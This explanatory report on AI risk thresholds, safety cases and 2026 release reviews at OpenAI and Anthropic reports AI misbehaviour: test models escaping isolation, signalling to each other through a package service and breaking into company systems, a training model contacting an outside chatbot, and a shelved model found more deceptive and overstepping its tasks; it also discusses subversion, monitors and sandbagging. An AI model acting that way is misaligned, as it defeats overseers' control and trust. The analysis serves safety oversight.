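In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, weighing a technology's benefits against its harms. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* contrasts this with AI, where risk management relies mainly on companies governing themselves. The European code has made oversight stricter, but signatories still write their own acceptance criteria.

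The main objection to letting companies decide is that other people bear most of the risk. In the earlier example of a release worth $2 billion and a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the release was worthwhile only if it added less than 0.2 percentage points of risk. Suppose the $2 billion is all profit for the company. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion, so if its managers consider only its own money, they will accept an added risk of up to two percentage points, ten times as much.

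Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, but want companies to set their own for now. This makes sense because companies know far more about their models, and a regulator that chose a number today would have little evidence for it. Politicians may also be reluctant to say how many deaths they would accept, and a regulator can set a limit so strict that people lose a useful medical tool to avoid a tiny risk.

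A regulator's limit, unlike a company's, could cover all companies together. If a government accepted a total risk of one in 10,000 per year and there were ten developers, it could allow each of them one in 100,000. This would close the gap left by limits on individual releases. The government would have to decide how much risk to allow an eleventh company, and developers in other countries could use up the allowance by releasing models without its permission.

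Companies could publish their limits in the meantime, and the AI Office could challenge any it considered too high. The office can already ask how a company's criteria keep risk acceptable, since signatories must justify this in writing.

### Choosing a method for its answer

Any numerical limit gives a company a reason to look for a method that produces a lower number. If an estimate is above the limit, even honest staff will look hard for mistakes that made it too high, whereas they will probably go ahead with the launch if it is below. When only the high estimates are rechecked, the final ones will be too low on average.

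The methods described so far involve choices that a company could make to get an estimate below the limit, such as using the median instead of the mean, or simulated experts instead of human ones. Suppose the true risk is above the limit, and each of five defensible methods has an independent 30% chance of estimating it to be below the limit. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

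Capability thresholds don't solve the problem, because a company can also choose easier tests or move the threshold. Under the European code, each set of tiers must include at least one that the model hasn't reached, but if a model reaches the top tier, the company can add another above it. The company would have to explain why the risk was still acceptable.

The code also requires signatories to explain their assumptions and to choose a safety margin that takes into account how accurate similar assessments were in the past. They must report all relevant test results, but no rule clearly requires them to report risk estimates that they made and then discarded.

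Each company could write its method for estimating risk into its safety framework before it has any results, including whom it will ask and how it will combine their answers. This would be simpler than having regulators prescribe a single method, which would be premature while experts disagree about which one is best. Signatories already have to give the AI Office every new version of the framework within five business days of approving it, with a list of changes and the reasons for them. With the method in the framework, a company that switched from the mean to the median a week before a launch would have to explain why.

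## Release reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The European code lets companies state their risk estimates in words, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do so in public. In 2026, both companies changed how they review their models, OpenAI largely because some of its models escaped from a test.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on computers that should have had no connection to the internet. The models got past the controls and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises OpenAI's account that agents that should have been separate left each other messages in an internal software package service, then used it to reach the internet.

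OpenAI did not plan to release the research model that was mainly responsible, so a review just before launch would not have covered it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards.

### Three stages at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

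| Stage | What changes | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The model can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Many more people use the model, and some want to do harm | The model's own good behaviour, filters and later investigation of suspicious users |

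OpenAI says the danger changes greatly when its staff start using a model. Before then, it tests whether the model evades security restrictions, replays records of past programming work to see how the model tends to behave, and checks how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if, for example, its written reasoning shows when it intends to cheat. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks on its safeguards, and re-examines the alarms that monitors raised during staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

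This is close to Koessler and Schuett's 2023 recommendation that companies assess risks several times, starting before training. It also treats staff use much more seriously than the experts in that year's survey did.

On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It now stops a job automatically when it detects such a connection, and its central control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

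The time it takes to stop an AI model would be useful in a risk model, since it limits how much the AI can do first. OpenAI doesn't appear to use such times to estimate a probability of harm, or to publish such probabilities at all. Its main published standard for release is still that risks should be "sufficiently minimized".

OpenAI does name some structured methods. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a submission to the OECD, describes using structured scorecards at various stages and a "holistic assessment" before release. A scorecard resembles the checklists and risk matrices that Koessler and Schuett recommended. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California's SB 53 and the European AI Act, names ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. OpenAI's most ambitious method is the safety case.

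### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by evidence, such as test results or records of how the system has behaved. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can then say which claim is weak.

Four claims that OpenAI has asked an outside organisation, Apollo Research, to assess could form part of such a case. They concern subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

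1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during staff use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The third claim relies on the fourth. If monitors can't recognise subversion, OpenAI's six months without an alarm are very weak evidence that none occurred. The second claim has a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over.

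Confidence in the whole argument can be much lower than confidence in its parts. Suppose a safety case needs 20 independent claims to be true, and reviewers are 99% sure of each:

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

They should be only about 82% sure that all 20 claims are true. To be 99% sure of the whole case, they would need to be about 99.95% sure of each one.

Real claims are rarely independent, but this can make a safety case stronger when it requires every claim to hold. If 20 claims, each 99% likely to be true, were all true or false together, reviewers could be 99% sure of the whole case. If no two claims could be false at once, which is the worst possibility, they could be 80% sure. Backup safeguards are less reliable when they are linked, because a shared cause makes them more likely to fail together, as in the example of the two reactor pumps. Reviewers therefore need to know whether a safety case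 requires every claim to hold or only one of several.

An 18% chance that some claim is false also doesn't mean an 18% chance of an accident, because the false claim may concern a safeguard that nobody ends up needing. To calculate the risk of harm from its confidence in the argument, the company would have to estimate what happens when each claim fails, and for that it would again need a risk model.

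The 99% is itself hard to justify. Testers can support some claims by counting. For example, if they stage 300 attempts at subversion and the monitors catch every one, they can be about 95% confident that the monitors catch at least 99% of similar attempts. But a real attempt may be quite different, and testers have no similar way to measure whether training gave a model a bad incentive. Reviewers may also have left out a claim that the argument needs.

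In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that nobody has seen before.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

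This is the clearest case in 2026 of an assessment changing a release decision, because the company gave up a launch that was probably only weeks away. When OpenAI consulted forecasters about GPT-4, outsiders couldn't tell whether the forecasters' answers had affected the decision.

To make the decision, OpenAI needed only a standard that the model failed to meet, not a probability of catastrophe. A capability threshold would not have been enough, because the reported problem was the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. Equally capable models can differ a lot in whether they read files they shouldn't, just as equally skilled programmers can.

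But without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed the standard or failed badly. They also can't compare it with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, to see how much OpenAI improved the model's behaviour.

### Risk reports at Anthropic

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues in prose that the danger from its models is at some stated level. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating AI research was "very low". Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't appear to publish a probability or a range for such risks.

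Anthropic's policy calls for something like a risk model in words. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, quotes the March 2025 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. For each capability threshold, Anthropic had to map the most likely and serious threats, including who might attack, by what route, and which missing abilities were holding attackers back. If it concluded that a model was still well below a threshold, it had to make a positive case for this in a capability report. SaferAI used much the same elements in its ransomware study and added numbers to them.

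METR has had access to a good deal of private material for its reviews. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for its review. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the company to update the public version to match. For its review of the February risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

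Employees therefore assess the risk first and outsiders check their work, much as Koessler and Schuett suggested for cross-impact analysis. But METR judges an argument Anthropic has already written, so its view is fully independent only if it writes down its own estimate before reading Anthropic's conclusion.

Collman and colleagues report that under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, if a model reached one of the "critical capability levels", a governance body had to find its safety case adequate before general release. DeepMind also planned to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities and risks "where appropriate", before and during training. It came closer to asking for probabilities than the other companies did in their frameworks, but it did not explain how to estimate them or what level would be too high.

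The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. It credited OpenAI with a broader set of tests and a variety of outside testers. A company can evidently rank first for risk assessment without publishing a numerical estimate of the risk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, AI companies had a lot of control over what outside evaluators published. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. METR did get useful access, including to the model's unedited reasoning. It had received similar access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

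After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

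In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
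| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with no payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information and delay publishing their reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a security hole that criminals could use, but less reasonable if a company launches the model before the report is published.

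Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects what readers can judge.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more serious restriction. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that only OpenAI employees can use, but they are not allowed to publish results about such models. This rule would cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before release. The public could therefore learn how well OpenAI's tests work only on models that passed them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

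Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

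The assessors can still learn things that no outsider could learn from a finished model. For instance, METR will be able to examine versions of a model from different points in training and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. If METR finds 20 incidents and the monitors caught 15 of them, OpenAI will have some evidence of how often its monitors miss incidents.

### The October dismissals

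Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to say what they think. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

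The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts.

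Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the details of what the researchers shared may be confidential. But the dismissals could make employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model will cause a serious incident, while the company's draft report rates the risk as "low". If the engineer isn't sure which supporting facts are secret, the safest choice is to say nothing, and METR would then hear mostly from people who agree with the draft.

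The terms that OpenAI announced in November give employees a clearer procedure for contacting Apollo, but don't let them do so privately. According to NPR, when an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance makes contact, Apollo must inform the company before having a substantive conversation with that employee. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

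METR or Apollo could run an anonymous survey asking 50 employees for the probability of a serious incident within a year of release, then publish the spread of answers. Publishing the estimates would disclose very little about how a model works. If the median were 1% but ten people said 20%, the assessors would know to find out why.

### The chance of missing a danger

Collman and colleagues published their critique in 2025 through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI far more capable than people. The critique represents their own views, not the institute's. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that none included a process for producing well-calibrated estimates of risk. In particular, the companies did not estimate the chance that they would fail to anticipate a dangerous ability or to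 notice one that a model already had.

If a company reports only that its new model passed tests for a dangerous ability, readers can't tell how likely the model is to have that ability anyway. Suppose the company thought before testing that there was a 20% chance the model had the ability, and the tests miss it 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability and 20 of those would pass. The 800 models without it would all pass too, if the tests never raise false alarms. So 20 of the 820 models that pass, or 2.4%, would have the ability. If the tests missed it half the time, the figure would be 11%.

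The company could roughly estimate how often its tests miss an ability by training 50 models to hide one and counting how many its testers catch. But a model under review might sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test) more cleverly than the 50 practice models did.

Dangers that nobody has thought of are even harder to assess. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic said it would make a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that the omitted threats could together still pose a substantial risk. They would accept a rough guess for the total, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

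Some of their criticisms are out of date. They judged OpenAI by its December 2023 framework, which the company replaced in April 2025. They also complained that Anthropic had standards for deployment and security but none for training, whereas OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before it continues a major training run. But their main complaint, that companies don't quantify what they might have missed, still seems to apply to both.

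Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid such numbers because honest ones would look unacceptable to investors and politicians. Another possible explanation is a lack of evidence. A company can use test results to estimate whether a model can hack a bank, but it has almost nothing to go on when estimating the danger from routes nobody has imagined. Managers may feel that publishing a guess of 2% would mislead people more than publishing no number. They could still give the guess to outside assessors in private, which Collman and colleagues consider a useful second best, provided the people who hear it have the skill to challenge it and the power to stop the work.

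Capability thresholds are easier to use because companies can measure abilities more reliably than they can estimate harm. They also make it clear what staff should do next. When OpenAI decided that Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, its rules required stronger safeguards.

Thresholds may also be easier for competitors to agree on. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI surpasses people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies might be able to agree on a common set of tests for this, but they would find it much harder to agree on an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

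But thresholds are easy to use partly because they leave out the question that Collman and colleagues ask. A threshold works only if the tests detect that a model has crossed it, so a company that relies on thresholds has even more reason to measure how often its tests are wrong. It could publish that error rate without estimating the probability of any catastrophe.
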